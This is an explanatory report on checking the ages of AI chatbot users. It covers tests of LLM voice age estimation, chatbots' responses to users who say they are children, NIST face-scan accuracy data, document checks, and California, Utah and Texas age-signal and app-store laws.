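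The 42.5% error rate excludes cases where the model refused to answer or the request failed, but an app still has to decide how to treat the child in those cases. If it treated every user without an answer as a child, the error rate would fall to 14.7%, and if it treated them all as adults, the rate would rise to 80.1%. A published error rate therefore means little unless the provider also says how its app handles missing answers.

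Children are more likely to pass an age check if they can retry it. With various background noises added, Gemini wrongly classified children as over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. But Stewart and colleagues asked about each child 27 times, and 19 of the 28 children passed as over 13 at least once. A product that lets users retry until they pass would have let in about two-thirds of them.

Some failures occurred because a faulty software library garbled the children's audio sent to Gemini for months. Gemini still returned confident estimates, including an age of 48 for a 7-year-old. The models also gave contradictory answers, classifying a speaker as over 18 but not over 13 in 3.2% of paired answers.

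Stewart and colleagues found that a simple rule reduces errors on audio. If an app accepts a speaker as over 13 only when the model both classifies them as over 13 and estimates an age of at least 13, the error rate falls below 3% in ten of twelve tests. But the study included no teenagers or adults, so it can't show how many older users the rule would flag, and a model that classified everyone as a child would have scored perfectly. The study also tested general-purpose models with simple questions, and OpenAI doesn't mention voice among its examples of the signals it uses to estimate age in ChatGPT.

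### Why a chatbot can recognise a child and do nothing

In 720 of their experiments, Figueira and colleagues posed as children. No chatbot ended a conversation or blocked the user, even after the "child" stated an age. A chatbot twice suggested talking to a trusted adult, but not about whether the child should be using the chatbot.

They then built their own version with Gemini 3, from the same family of models that had let children carry on. They told it to keep a running estimate of the user's age and, once confident the user was under 13, to suggest talking to a parent and end the chat. With these instructions, it stopped 59 of 60 short chats in which the child stated an age or grade, and it stopped every long chat with a child before the fourth age check. After a single hint, it stopped only 6 of 72 chats, all 6 with 5-year-olds.

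Because the researchers weren't logged in, the provider had no account to move to a teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with accounts. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the institute's testers registered as adults and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote several times that they were 13. ChatGPT remarked on how differently people grow "at 13", but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

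If each account had an independent 12% chance of being missed, the chance of missing even two accounts would be only 1.4%. So the 12% figure probably doesn't apply to accounts like these in the first week that they act like a teenager's. The testers' messages clearly suggested a teenager, but their habits may not have, since adults doing a job may not log in when a 13-year-old would. A teenager's account might also be moved to the safer version later, in the second week or the tenth. But OpenAI says it chooses that version when it is unsure, and here it left users who said they were 13 in the adult version.

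The likely explanation is that the language model that writes ChatGPT's replies does not set the account's age category. That category is stored elsewhere, and a separate age-prediction model helps decide it. If the language model writes "at 13" in a reply, the category stays the same unless OpenAI has built software to pass that information on. OpenAI has not published the design in detail, but it describes using general topics, times of day and usage over time, which is consistent with a model that relies on broad patterns and could miss a single sentence stating the user's age.

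There are reasons not to change an account based on one sentence such as "I'm 13." It might be a line from a novel, a parent might have typed it for a child, or a family might share the account. Zhang and colleagues treat deciding whether to look for a minor as a separate problem. Even after tuning, their system failed to start looking in about 14% of the cases where it should have. They advise against basing serious automatic decisions on the result alone.

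Those reasons are weaker when the same user says it repeatedly over several days. OpenAI could then ask the user to verify their age, or send the conversation to a reviewer, which Anthropic says it does after a single mention. Figueira and colleagues argue that a child who states their age in a chat has given the provider actual knowledge under COPPA. The FTC's guidance says that an announcement such as a post giving the child's school grade may count as actual knowledge in some circumstances. The guidance was not written with chatbots in mind, and Figueira and colleagues want regulators to clarify it.

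## How accurate are face scans and identity documents?

Persona, which checks some users' ages for OpenAI and Anthropic, uses selfies and identity documents. The best face scans rarely mistake a 14-year-old for a 25-year-old, but they can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. An identity document can make that distinction reliably if the user has one.

### From a face to an age

A face scan starts with a photo or short video from the user's phone or laptop. Software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the user to turn their head, because a child might otherwise hold up a photo of an adult. The software then finds the face in the image and passes it to a trained model, which estimates the person's age as a number, such as 21.4. The service compares this estimate with its cutoff.

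To train the model, developers collect photos of many people of known age. The model estimates each person's age, and the training software adjusts it to make later estimates more accurate. The developers don't specify which features to use, such as wrinkles or a heavier jaw, so even they may not know which ones the model relies on.

Age estimation needs only one photo and no name, unlike face recognition, which compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person.

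The main public tests of this software come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test using photos of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000, always holding the camera the same way. NIST ran 1,991 of these photos through each age-estimation program. Kalina was usually only a day older from one photo to the next, but the average program's estimate changed by one to three years. Lighting and hair probably account for much of this.

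The first six programs also nearly always overestimated age, often by about five years. Software overestimates some people's ages, just as strangers do, and a second photo won't help.

### What an average error leaves out

Developers usually advertise a program's mean absolute error, the average number of years by which its estimates are too high or too low. If it estimates three 17-year-olds to be 15, 17 and 22, its errors are 2, 0 and 5 years, so its mean absolute error is about 2.3 years.

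Mean absolute error doesn't measure how many minors will pass a cutoff. A program that estimates every 17-year-old to be 14 and one that estimates every 17-year-old to be 20 would both have a mean absolute error of three years. With a cutoff of 18, the first would stop all the 17-year-olds and the second would let them all through.

*Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a report published by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends giving the standard deviation as well, which helps show whether a program makes occasional large mistakes. But it wouldn't distinguish between the two imaginary programs, because neither program's errors vary, so a buyer needs the miss rate at the cutoff they plan to use.

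Real programs with the same average error also differ in how many minors they let through. In NIST's August 2025 results, programs from Cognitec, Innovatrics and the Czech Technical University all had a mean absolute error of 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24 on the same set of photos. With a cutoff of 25, they let through 2.7%, 5.5% and 6.4% of 17-year-olds, respectively.

There is still no finished international standard for comparing age checks. According to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, the part of the standard that covers analysis and comparison was a committee draft in March 2026.

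### The US government's tests

NIST's August 2025 results cover 33 programs from 20 developers and about 11 million photos from visa applications in Mexico, US immigration offices, US border crossings and American police stations. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security supported the work and let NIST use their photos. Neither sells age checks, which is a good reason to trust these results over a vendor's.

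Developers take part in NIST's evaluation voluntarily and, according to NIST, for free. They choose what to submit, which may be a prototype that differs from the product they sell. The evaluation also excludes checks that a live person is present, attempts to deceive the camera, and the option to retake a photo after failing.

The software has improved. On the same Mexican visa photos, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 years in 2025. The table below shows how often three of the newer programs judged people photographed in immigration offices to be at least 25.

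| Actual age | Idemia | Regula | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 12.0% | 24.2% |

In that update, Idemia's program had the lowest miss rate for 17-year-olds, at 1.9%, while the worst program missed 52% of them. A law that requires only "facial age estimation" could therefore permit very good checks or nearly useless ones.

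Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, by May 2026, a Dermalog program had the lowest miss rate at a cutoff of 25, at 1.7%. That figure is probably for 17-year-olds, as NIST's earlier headline figures were. Its margin of error is one percentage point, so it may not be a real improvement on Idemia's result.

All these rates come from well-lit photos of people without glasses against a plain background. The border photos, which officers took quickly with a webcam, are probably closer to a selfie in a dim bedroom. With a cutoff of 25, Yoti's miss rate for girls aged 14 to 17 was 5.6% on the office photos and 19.7% on the border photos. Idemia's rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%.

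### What a buffer costs

Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years. Their standard deviation is then about 1.25 times that, or 3.1 years.

Someone who has just turned 17 will pass a cutoff of 18 if the program overestimates their age by at least one year, or 0.32 standard deviations, which happens about 37% of the time. If the service sets the cutoff at 25 as a buffer, the program would have to overestimate the same person's age by at least eight years, or about 2.6 standard deviations, which happens about 0.5% of the time.

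But a person who has just turned 20 passes the same cutoff of 25 only if the scan overestimates their age by at least five years, so about 94% of people that age must give further proof.

Regula's program had the lowest error that NIST measured on the office photos for ages 18 to 24, at 2.2 years. The table repeats the calculation with that figure and compares the result with the program's actual performance.

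| | Bell curve, error of 2.5 years | Bell curve, error of 2.2 years | Regula's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass a cutoff of 18 | 37% | 36% | Not in NIST's tables |
| 17-year-olds who pass a cutoff of 25 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 20-year-olds who need further proof at a cutoff of 25 | 94% | 97% | 88% |

The measured miss rate is more than ten times what the bell curve predicts, partly because NIST's 17-year-olds include people about to turn 18. But treating them all as 17 and a half raises the prediction only to about 0.3%. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes errors centred on zero with the same spread for everyone, when the software consistently overestimates some people's ages. NIST's 2.4% is also an average that gives equal weight to 12 groups defined by sex and region of birth, and a few of those groups have much higher rates than the rest.

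The bell curve is therefore fairly accurate near the cutoff but poor at predicting rare, large mistakes. A vendor who calculates a miss rate from the average error will make a buffer look safer than it is.

Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated the cutoff needed to keep the miss rate below a given level. Regula's program needs a cutoff of 22 to let through fewer than 10% of 17-year-olds, 23 for fewer than 5%, and 26 for fewer than 1%.

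If a service had equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71, Regula's program would require further proof of age from 12.6% of them with a cutoff of 25 and from 19.0% with a cutoff of 28. These shares would be higher on a service whose adults are mostly in their twenties.

NIST pairs this figure with a combined miss rate for minors, which it calls "ineffectiveness". NIST says the combined rate gives less weight to younger children because they are less likely to try to get in, but the published values don't fit that description. Regula's combined rate is 0.3% at a cutoff of 25, below its miss rate for 15-year-olds and far below its 2.4% for 17-year-olds. The calculation seems to have given the youngest children the most weight, so the rates for each age are a better guide.

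### Australia's trial

The Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before its age limit for social media took effect. The trial was run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age checks. The final report, published in 2025, covered 48 providers and concluded that age assurance could work privately, efficiently and effectively in Australia, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*. *Part A*, on the trial's website, lists Apple, Snap and Yoti among the companies involved.

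The trial's conclusion that age assurance can work is weaker than a finding that it makes few mistakes at a particular age. The trial also covered everything from document checks to parental consent, so its general conclusion is little evidence of how accurate face scans are at age 16.

Persona's result is the most relevant to AI assistants. Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* calculates from the trial's data that Persona had the lowest mean absolute error, 1.55 years, compared with 1.66 for a competitor. Paravision supplies Persona's age-estimation model, so it was evaluating its own technology. Inclusion in NIST's August 2025 results would have allowed an independent comparison, but neither company appears in them.

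Even an error of 1.55 years is large when a one-year difference in age matters. If errors follow a bell curve, about 30% of people who have just turned 15 would pass a cutoff of 16, and about 30% of those who have just turned 17 would fail it and have to prove their age. The trial's report also acknowledged problems at a threshold of 13, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*.

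The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that opposes the age limit, objects that the trial team appointed the report's only peer reviewer and that some advisers resigned in protest. These complaints are a reason to prefer NIST's figures to the trial's where the two overlap, though they don't show that the trial's measurements are wrong.

### Whose age the software gets wrong

Of the 33 programs NIST tested, 30 let through a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys the same age when the cutoff was 25. Yoti's newest program let through 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys, so a service that relied on it would protect girls less well.

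Region of birth matters too. Cognitec's program let through 2.7% of 17-year-olds on average, but that average conceals large differences:

| Region of birth | Girls aged 17 judged to be 25 or older | Boys aged 17 judged to be 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 9% | 4% |
| East Africa | 8% | 0.6% |
| South Asia | 3% | 1.4% |
| South East Asia | 2% | 2% |
| East Asia | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.6% | 0% |

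Some of these groups are small, so the 9% could plausibly be 6% or 12%. The gap between West African girls and Eastern European boys is still far too large to be due to chance.

Face scan programs differ in which groups they get wrong most often. An older Dermalog program did worst with Eastern European girls, letting through 31% of them at age 17, compared with 7% of West African girls. A single adjustment therefore can't correct the bias in every program, so a service has to test the program it uses on people like its own users.

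NIST did not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that lighting and camera settings make skin tone hard to judge from a photo, and that it is only one of many features a model might use, along with cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape. They used country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and left out countries with high immigration from other continents, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The results may therefore not apply to, for example, Black teenagers born in Ohio.

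Australia's trial reported no significant evidence that error rates differed by skin tone. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings could be correct. People with similar skin tones can have very different ancestry, so a comparison by skin tone may hide differences in accuracy between backgrounds.

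These gaps also affect adults. If software underestimates the ages of people in one group more often, more adults in that group have to show an identity document.

### How a document check works

A document check asks whether the document is genuine, what birth date it gives and whether it belongs to the person presenting it.

Software tests whether a document is genuine by comparing the user's photo of it with the layout, typeface and security features that the issuing authority uses. Passports have a strip of machine-readable text with check digits, which the issuer calculates from details such as the birth date. If someone alters the date, or the software misreads it, the digits usually no longer match. Many passports also contain a chip that a phone can read. The issuing government signs the chip's data digitally, so a forger can't change the birth date without invalidating the signature.

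The software then compares the photo on the document with a new selfie, using face recognition this time, and usually checks again that a live person is present. Without this step, a 14-year-old could pass using a parent's passport.

A genuine birth date on an identity document gives an exact age, so the check can refuse someone one day short of 18 and accept them the next day, without a buffer. The remaining errors come from reading the document, deciding whether it is genuine, and matching it to the person. Glare can hide part of a driving licence, and a name change can make a valid document look suspicious. A forgery can also get through, as can a boy who uses his older brother's licence and looks like him.

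Small error rates add up across the steps. If each of the three steps wrongly refused 2% of honest users, and the mistakes were unrelated, the whole check would refuse about 6% of them. The 2% is an invented figure, because there is much less public evidence on document checks than on face scans. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children, of which 25 discussed accuracy, error or fairness and 52 discussed rights and access.

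Ma and colleagues also found that researchers rarely identify who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child. The verification company judges the document, but the AI company decides what to do with the result. A refused user may not know which company made the mistake.

Companies may also keep copies of the document or selfie, which creates a risk of leaks that a face scan with immediate deletion avoids.

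### People without documents

Most adults in rich countries have some photo identification, but it may be out of date. A University of Maryland survey published in 2024 found that about 9% of adult US citizens had no current driving licence, and just over 1% had no government photo identification at all. Black and Hispanic citizens were more likely than white citizens to lack a licence.

The number of adults this would exclude depends on which documents a service accepts. With Regula's program and a cutoff of 25, 88% of 20-year-olds need further proof. If 20-year-olds were as likely as other adults to have identity documents, about 8% of 20-year-olds would be unable to prove their age to a service that accepted only driving licences, and about 1% to a service that accepted any government photo identification. Even 1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people on a service as large as ChatGPT.

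Teenagers are much less likely than adults to have a suitable document. Most American 16-year-olds don't have a driving licence, and 13-year-olds are too young to get one. A passport is often the only official photo ID a 13-year-old can get in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and families who don't travel abroad may never have applied for one. School cards often don't show a birth date, and outside companies can't easily verify them.

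Teenagers can prove their age more easily in countries with compulsory identity cards. Spain requires one from age 14, and Germany requires an identity card or passport from 16. The same rule can therefore be easy for a teenager in Spain to satisfy but hard for one in the UK, which has no compulsory identity card.

Even a teenager with a passport may have trouble with the face match. British, American and Australian passports for children under 16 last only five years because children's faces change quickly, but a 15-year-old's photo can still show them at 10.

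### Why 13 and 16 are harder to check than 18

Measured in years, age-estimation software is more accurate with young children than with adults. The best program in NIST's tests was off by about four months on average for babies under 1, compared with three and a half years for 30-year-olds. The error is smaller in childhood because faces change so much from year to year. By the early teens, though, it is larger than the one-year gap between 12 and 13, and puberty makes some children look years older than their classmates.

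The evidence is also thinner at these ages. Of NIST's four large photo sets, only the Mexican visa photos include anyone under 14. In NIST's October 2024 test for ages 13 to 16, a Yoti program's estimates were off by an average of 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The program placed only 57% of people aged 13 to 16 in that age range, and it wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12.

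Yoti's own figure from July 2025 was an average error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. Some of the difference may be due to improvements in the technology, but Yoti was also testing its own product on different photos.

A buffer above the age threshold works tolerably well when the threshold is 18, because most adults are well past it. A 40-year-old easily passes a cutoff of 25, and most of the 20-year-olds it stops can show an identity document. When the threshold is 13, nearly all the teenagers the rule is supposed to admit fall within the buffer.

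Suppose a service wants to let through only 1% of children who have just turned 12. If its age estimates have an error of 1.88 years and the errors follow a bell curve, it needs a cutoff of about 17 and a half. It would then ask 93% of those who have just turned 14 for further proof of age, and 58% of those who have just turned 17. With Yoti's figure of 1.1 years, the cutoff drops to about 15, but 81% of those who have just turned 14 would still need further proof.

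Measured results show the same problem when the minimum age is 16. To let through fewer than 1% of 15-year-olds, Idemia's program needs a cutoff of 23. Fewer than 5% of 17-year-olds pass at that cutoff, so the service would ask more than 95% of them for a document, even though they have been old enough for at least a year.

A service with a teen version must check two age boundaries, one to keep out children under 13 and one to separate teenagers from adults. A wrong estimate could put a 12-year-old in the teen version or a 17-year-old in the adult one, and neither is likely to have a driving licence to prove their age. For many children near these ages, the best evidence is a parent's word or a birth date already stored on the family's devices.

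## Can a device, an app store or a parent vouch for a user's age?

Whoever sets up a child's phone usually knows how old the child is. From January 2027, California will require the makers of operating systems to ask for that age once and pass the user's age range to apps. Texas already requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's permission before a minor downloads an app, and Utah will do the same from May 2027. An assistant's maker can then rely on an age that someone else collected, but this helps only if the age is right.

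### How California's age signal works

California passed the Digital Age Assurance Act in 2025 and revised it in September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the revised text. Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 14-year-old, who wants ChatGPT:

1. The operating system asks for the age or birth date of the phone's main user, and the mother enters it.
2. The operating system works out which of four ranges applies: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
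3. When the teenager downloads ChatGPT and opens it, OpenAI must request the range from the operating system or the app store.
4. OpenAI receives the answer "13 to 15", without the birth date.
5. The law then treats OpenAI as having actual knowledge of that range, even if OpenAI ignores the answer.

The last step matters most, because COPPA's actual-knowledge standard has given companies little reason to learn their users' ages. A company that must request a user's age, and is then treated as knowing it, can no longer claim not to know it. This also applies on the company's website, so OpenAI couldn't treat a teenager's account as an adult's when the teenager logs in there.

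The act does not specify what a company must do with the age, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. Anthropic could refuse the 14-year-old, OpenAI could provide the teen version, and a weather app could change nothing. Companies' duties come from other laws. California's privacy law requires a parent's consent to sell the data of a child under 13 and the child's own consent from 13 to 15, according to *AB 1043*, the California Legislature's analysis of the original bill. The signal's boundaries at 13 and 16 match that law, so these ages also come from rules about data.

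If a company has "clear and convincing" internal information that a user's age differs from the one the phone provides, it must use that information instead. The act gives the example of a parent telling the company the age of a child who uses a linked account. It leaves unclear whether a teenager repeatedly writing "I'm 13" counts, or whether a prediction from account activity ever could.

Before July 2027, existing devices must have a way for their owners to enter an age. A company that breaks the law can owe up to $2,500 per affected child if it was negligent and up to $7,500 if it acted intentionally, but a company that tries in good faith to comply isn't liable for a wrong age signal.

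Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI supported the original act, according to Smalley's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, dropped its opposition to the revision after amendments in July (*A.B. 1856*, 2026). The act doesn't require an identity document, which makes it easier to accept but also means that nobody checks the birth date.

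### The stricter laws in Utah and Texas

Utah and Texas use the same four age ranges as California but give the app store more to do.

| | California | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the age | An adult enters it at setup | The app store verifies it | The app store verifies it |
| Parent's permission | Not required | Required for each download and purchase | Required for each download and purchase |
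| Status in December 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Main duties start 6 May 2027 | Enforceable while an appeal continues |

The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) requires app stores to check age using "commercially available methods" designed to be accurate, including a parent's statement of a minor's age. The store must link the minor's account to a parent's account. It must also get fresh permission if an app starts collecting new kinds of data, changes its age rating, or introduces ads or purchases for the first time.

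Texas goes further and requires parents to renew permission when a developer materially changes an app's functions or the user's experience. Utah removed a similar requirement in 2026. AI companies add features often, so a new voice mode in an assistant could send parents another request. These requests would keep parents informed, but parents who get too many may start approving them without reading.

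Utah's enforcement is weaker than its list of duties suggests. Only a harmed minor or their parent can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. They can sue a store for holding a minor to a contract without a parent's consent, misrepresenting what the parent is agreeing to, or improperly sharing age data. The provision on lawsuits doesn't cover a store's failure to verify a user's age.

Utah's legislature removed state enforcement from its app-store law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, challenged the law in court. CCIA withdrew its case on 21 April 2026, according to *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*. Mondaq's *Key Developments with State App Store Accountability Acts* explains that the amendments left no state enforcer to sue, so the case ended without a ruling on free speech. Louisiana has postponed its app-store law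 until July 2027.

### Is an app store a bookshop?

Courts have disagreed about what the Texas law regulates. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and to get a parent's permission before a minor could enter, then again before the minor could buy a book (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Pitman treated the law as a restriction on speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim.

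The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, thought this was probably a mistake and let the state enforce the law during the appeal. In its order of 4 June 2026 in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, the judges reasoned that downloading even a free app is a commercial transaction, because the user accepts a contract and gives personal data in exchange. On that reasoning, the law faces the easier test for commercial speech, and Texas needs to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its aims.

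The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July. On 4 August, the appeals court heard arguments about whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). The June order is only a prediction of who will win, so Texas could still lose.

Both comparisons are partly right. A teenager who installs an assistant agrees to a contract about data, and a state has good reason to regulate such contracts. But a parent who refuses permission also keeps the teenager from the app's answers. The teenager can often get the same answers on the assistant's website, so requiring permission for the app restricts speech less than it would otherwise, but also protects the teenager less.

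### A wrong age that Anthropic can't correct

Anthropic is introducing the Claude app's block on minors state by state. The block relies on age signals from Apple's and Google's app stores, and it can stop someone from signing in to an existing account as well as creating a new one.

If the app store has the wrong age for a user, Anthropic can't correct it, because the age is part of the user's Apple or Google account. The user must contact Apple or Google, and someone in a family group may also have to ask the parent or guardian who entered the age when creating the account. A 19-year-old might therefore need a parent's help to use Claude if that parent entered the wrong birth year a decade ago.

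A successful appeal at ChatGPT, by contrast, corrects OpenAI's own record. Correcting the store's record has the advantage of also fixing the age for every other app. But a user may first have to work out which company made the mistake.

California's act may limit what companies can tell an adult who has been wrongly blocked. It prohibits them from prompting users to change their age information, presumably to stop apps from coaching children to claim that they are adults. The act has no explicit exception for telling an adult how to correct an error, although doing so seems harmless.

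Utah's law offers a simpler option for an adults-only service. From May 2027, a company such as Anthropic may ask the app store to stop minors from downloading its app.

### How companies ask for a parent's consent

COPPA requires a company to choose a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rules, a parent can return a signed form, use a payment card in a transaction that notifies the account holder, speak to trained staff, or provide an identity document. They can also answer questions whose answers a child would find hard to guess, or send photo identification with a selfie. If the company won't disclose the child's data to others, it may use email or text messages with a second step to confirm the reply.

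Most of these methods are better at showing that an adult took part than that the adult is the child's parent. A 20-year-old cousin could use a payment card or pass a selfie check. Birth certificates or custody papers would provide stronger evidence, but few families would upload them to let a child use a homework app. Utah's law accepts someone the store "reasonably" believes to be a parent or guardian.

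Google's supervised accounts give parents real control over Gemini because it stays off for children under 13 until a parent switches it on. Even then, according to Google, these children can't use the Keep Activity setting or start Gemini by saying "Hey Google".

Parents may not keep that control. Deseret News (2026) reports that Google emailed minors directly with instructions for removing parental controls, then backed down after criticism. If a system relies on supervised accounts, the age at which a child can end supervision matters as much as the minimum age for joining.

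By contrast, a teenager can use ChatGPT without linking to anyone else's account. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, either the parent or the teenager could send an invitation to link accounts, and the other had to accept. The parent could then set quiet hours, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Parents couldn't read the chats, but OpenAI could alert them if its systems and human reviewers found signs of serious distress. A teenager could unlink the account, but OpenAI would tell the parent.

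### How many parents use the controls

Few families use the optional parental controls inside apps. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022, and that only a small fraction of their parents had changed any settings.

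More parents use controls on the device itself. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit partly funded by technology companies, about half of American parents said they used them on their child's tablet or phone. The true difference between device and app controls is probably smaller, because parents may overstate their use in a survey, while the app companies counted accounts. Still, setting up one phone takes less work than linking accounts in a dozen apps.

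Parents have to know about an account before they can link it, and the Pew survey suggests that some don't know their teenager uses chatbots. They would at least find out if they received a request for permission to download ChatGPT.

### Parents who help children lie

A parent who knows a child's age may still not report it. In 2011, danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai, Jason Schultz and John Palfrey published a survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook's minimum age was 13, yet 36% of the parents said their child had joined before that age. Of those parents, 68% had helped create the account.

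Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child was on Facebook. Most of these parents knew when the child joined, and 76% helped them sign up. Only 53% of all the parents surveyed thought Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third of those thought it was just a recommendation. Not knowing the rule explains only part of this, because 78% of parents could accept a child breaking an age limit in some circumstances, such as to keep in touch with relatives or do schoolwork.

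The researchers argued that COPPA had led companies to exclude children, and that parents who wanted their children to have access had lied to get it. The survey is better evidence for the claim about parents than for the claim about companies, because it covered parents' behaviour and not companies' reasons.

Newer British research suggests that the habit has lasted. Ofcom found in 2022 that up to two-thirds of 8- to 12-year-olds with their own social media profiles had help from a parent or guardian setting one up. In 2024, 30% of parents of 5- to 7-year-olds told Ofcom they would let their child have a profile below the minimum age, up from 25% a year earlier. These findings concern social media, where children want to join their friends. Parents may feel less pressure to lie about a child's age so the child can use an AI assistant, or more if a teacher recommends it for homework.

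A false birth date on a phone would affect more than a false one on Facebook did, because every app would receive the wrong age range and the child could lose protections in all of them. This gives a careful parent a reason to enter the real date. But a parent who lies to unlock one game may also put the child in the adult version of ChatGPT.

### Would one check on the device suit everyone?

*Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025) presents California's system as a scalable way to protect children and their privacy. Asking for a user's age once would be less trouble than asking in every app. The system works best when a child has their own phone and a parent sets it up with the correct birth date.

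Many families share a tablet, but California's signal describes the device's primary user. It therefore identifies a 9-year-old using a parent's tablet as an adult, and the reverse error occurs when a parent uses the child's. Separate user accounts could solve this if the family switched between them every time. The act exempts companies from liability when someone else uses a shared device, but the child still gets the wrong version of the assistant.

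An assistant could compare the user age supplied by a device with its own estimate. Suppose the device labels 20% of minors as adults and 2% of adults as minors, while the assistant labels 12% of minors as adults, the rate reported for ChatGPT, and 5% of adults as minors. All of these figures except the 12% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated.

| Method | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
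|---|---|---|
| Device's age alone | 20% | 2% |
| Assistant's estimate alone | 12% | 5% |
| Whichever age is lower | 2.4% | 6.9% |

Using the lower age misses a minor only when both methods do, which is 20% of 12%, or 2.4%. But an adult ends up in the teen version if either method mistakes them for a minor. The actual miss rate would probably be higher than 2.4% because the two methods will often miss the same children. For example, a child with a parent's tablet may also use the parent's ChatGPT account.

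Utah requires developers to use the lower age when they first set safety features, at least if they have collected their own age data. California makes the age provided by the device the primary indicator unless the company has clear and convincing information that it is wrong. Utah's rule seems better for an assistant with a teen version. California's seems better for Claude, because an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses the whole service.

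Browsers leave a larger gap, because California's act requires a company to request the signal only when someone downloads and opens its app. A teenager who uses only ChatGPT's website never triggers that request. Earlier drafts of the revision, preserved by CalMatters, would have sent signals to browsers and some websites, but the legislature removed this provision before passing the bill. It also exempted operating systems whose licences let people copy, modify and redistribute them, which covers many versions of Linux. The exemption spares volunteer programmers a duty they might struggle to meet, but it leaves some laptops without a signal.

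The system also gives more responsibility to Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones. Google also makes Gemini, so it would supply users' ages to competing AI assistants. California requires both companies to restrict their own apps at least as much as other developers' and prohibits them from using data gathered under the act to compete unfairly. Those rules address favouritism but don't give users labelled with the wrong age an alternative to Apple or Google.

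Companies have tended to support age-check laws that require less of them. Social media companies welcomed Utah's law, which moved age checks to the app stores, while Apple and Google lobbied against it. Google then supported California's act, which requires it to ask for an age but not verify it.

Requiring a parent's permission creates a different problem for teenagers who need help with something they can't discuss at home, such as abuse or pregnancy. Civil liberties groups raised this objection to COPPA in 1998. The objection is somewhat weaker for an assistant, because a parent approves the app once and doesn't learn what the teenager asks. But some parents will refuse, and if a parent is the reason the teenager needs help, an alert about the teenager's distress could make matters worse.

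Texas exempts certain emergency-service apps from parental permission if they collect only the data they need and don't require an account. A general-purpose assistant is unlikely to qualify. Utah's original law had a similar exemption that named crisis hotlines, but the 2026 amendments deleted it. A teenager in Utah can still phone or text a hotline without downloading anything. Utah doesn't count married or legally emancipated teenagers as minors, though this won't help a 16-year-old who has left an unsafe home without going to court.

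## What do age checks cost in privacy, and can cryptography reduce it?

A phone that reports only "13 to 15" to an app reveals very little about its user. A photographed passport reveals a name, a face and a date of birth, and age inference requires a provider to keep analysing how people use their accounts. Adults lose privacy too, because a service can't tell who is a minor until it has checked. Ma and colleagues observe that rules requiring proof of age often lead services to collect identifying data about everyone.

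Cryptography can let an adult prove their age to an assistant without saying who they are. But someone still has to check a document first, and the more anonymous a proof is, the harder it is to tell who is using it.

### What each method collects

Lueks and colleagues describe what each kind of age check reveals and to whom. The table combines their account with published rules on how long companies keep the data.

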